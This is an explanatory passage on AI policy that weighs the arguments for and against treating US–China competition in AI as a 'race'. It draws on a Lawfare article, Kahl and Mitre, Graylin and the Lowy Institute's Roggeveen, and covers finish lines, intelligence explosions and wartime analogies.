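The Lawfare article argues that there is no AI race, at least not one that the United States must win at all costs. It says the idea is wrong as both a description of the world and a guide to action. A race implies a finish line, and competition in AI has none. Yet politicians of both parties use the idea of a race to oppose regulation or to stress what America stands to lose. Vice President JD Vance has worried that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", and the Democratic Senate leader Chuck Schumer has warned that a country behind in AI will be behind everywhere.

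This objection is strong against the White House plan but much weaker against Brose, who can reply that an intelligence explosion would create the finish line that ordinary technologies lack.

Another reply accepts that the competition is real but questions whether it is a sprint. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, count at least five races between America and China. The two countries compete to innovate, to use AI in national security and the economy, and to shape the technology that other countries adopt, and they also risk a race to the bottom. A country could be ahead in one race and behind in another. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, also accepts that the competition and its risks are real, but questions whether reaching AGI first would give anyone a permanent advantage. Both positions give a government reason to invest heavily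 in AI but little reason to skip safety tests.

Roggeveen, of the Australian think tank the Lowy Institute, explains why the two sides misunderstand each other. It mattered greatly that Nazi Germany didn't get the atomic bomb first, but it is less clear that coming second or third made much difference during the Cold War. Whether AI is a race like the one against Nazi Germany depends on whether it will be a more important weapon than nuclear arms, and on whether America and China are already in a struggle for survival. The second condition is easy to overlook. A government could correctly expect superintelligence but wrongly treat its rival as a wartime enemy, and acting on that mistake could help make the rival one.
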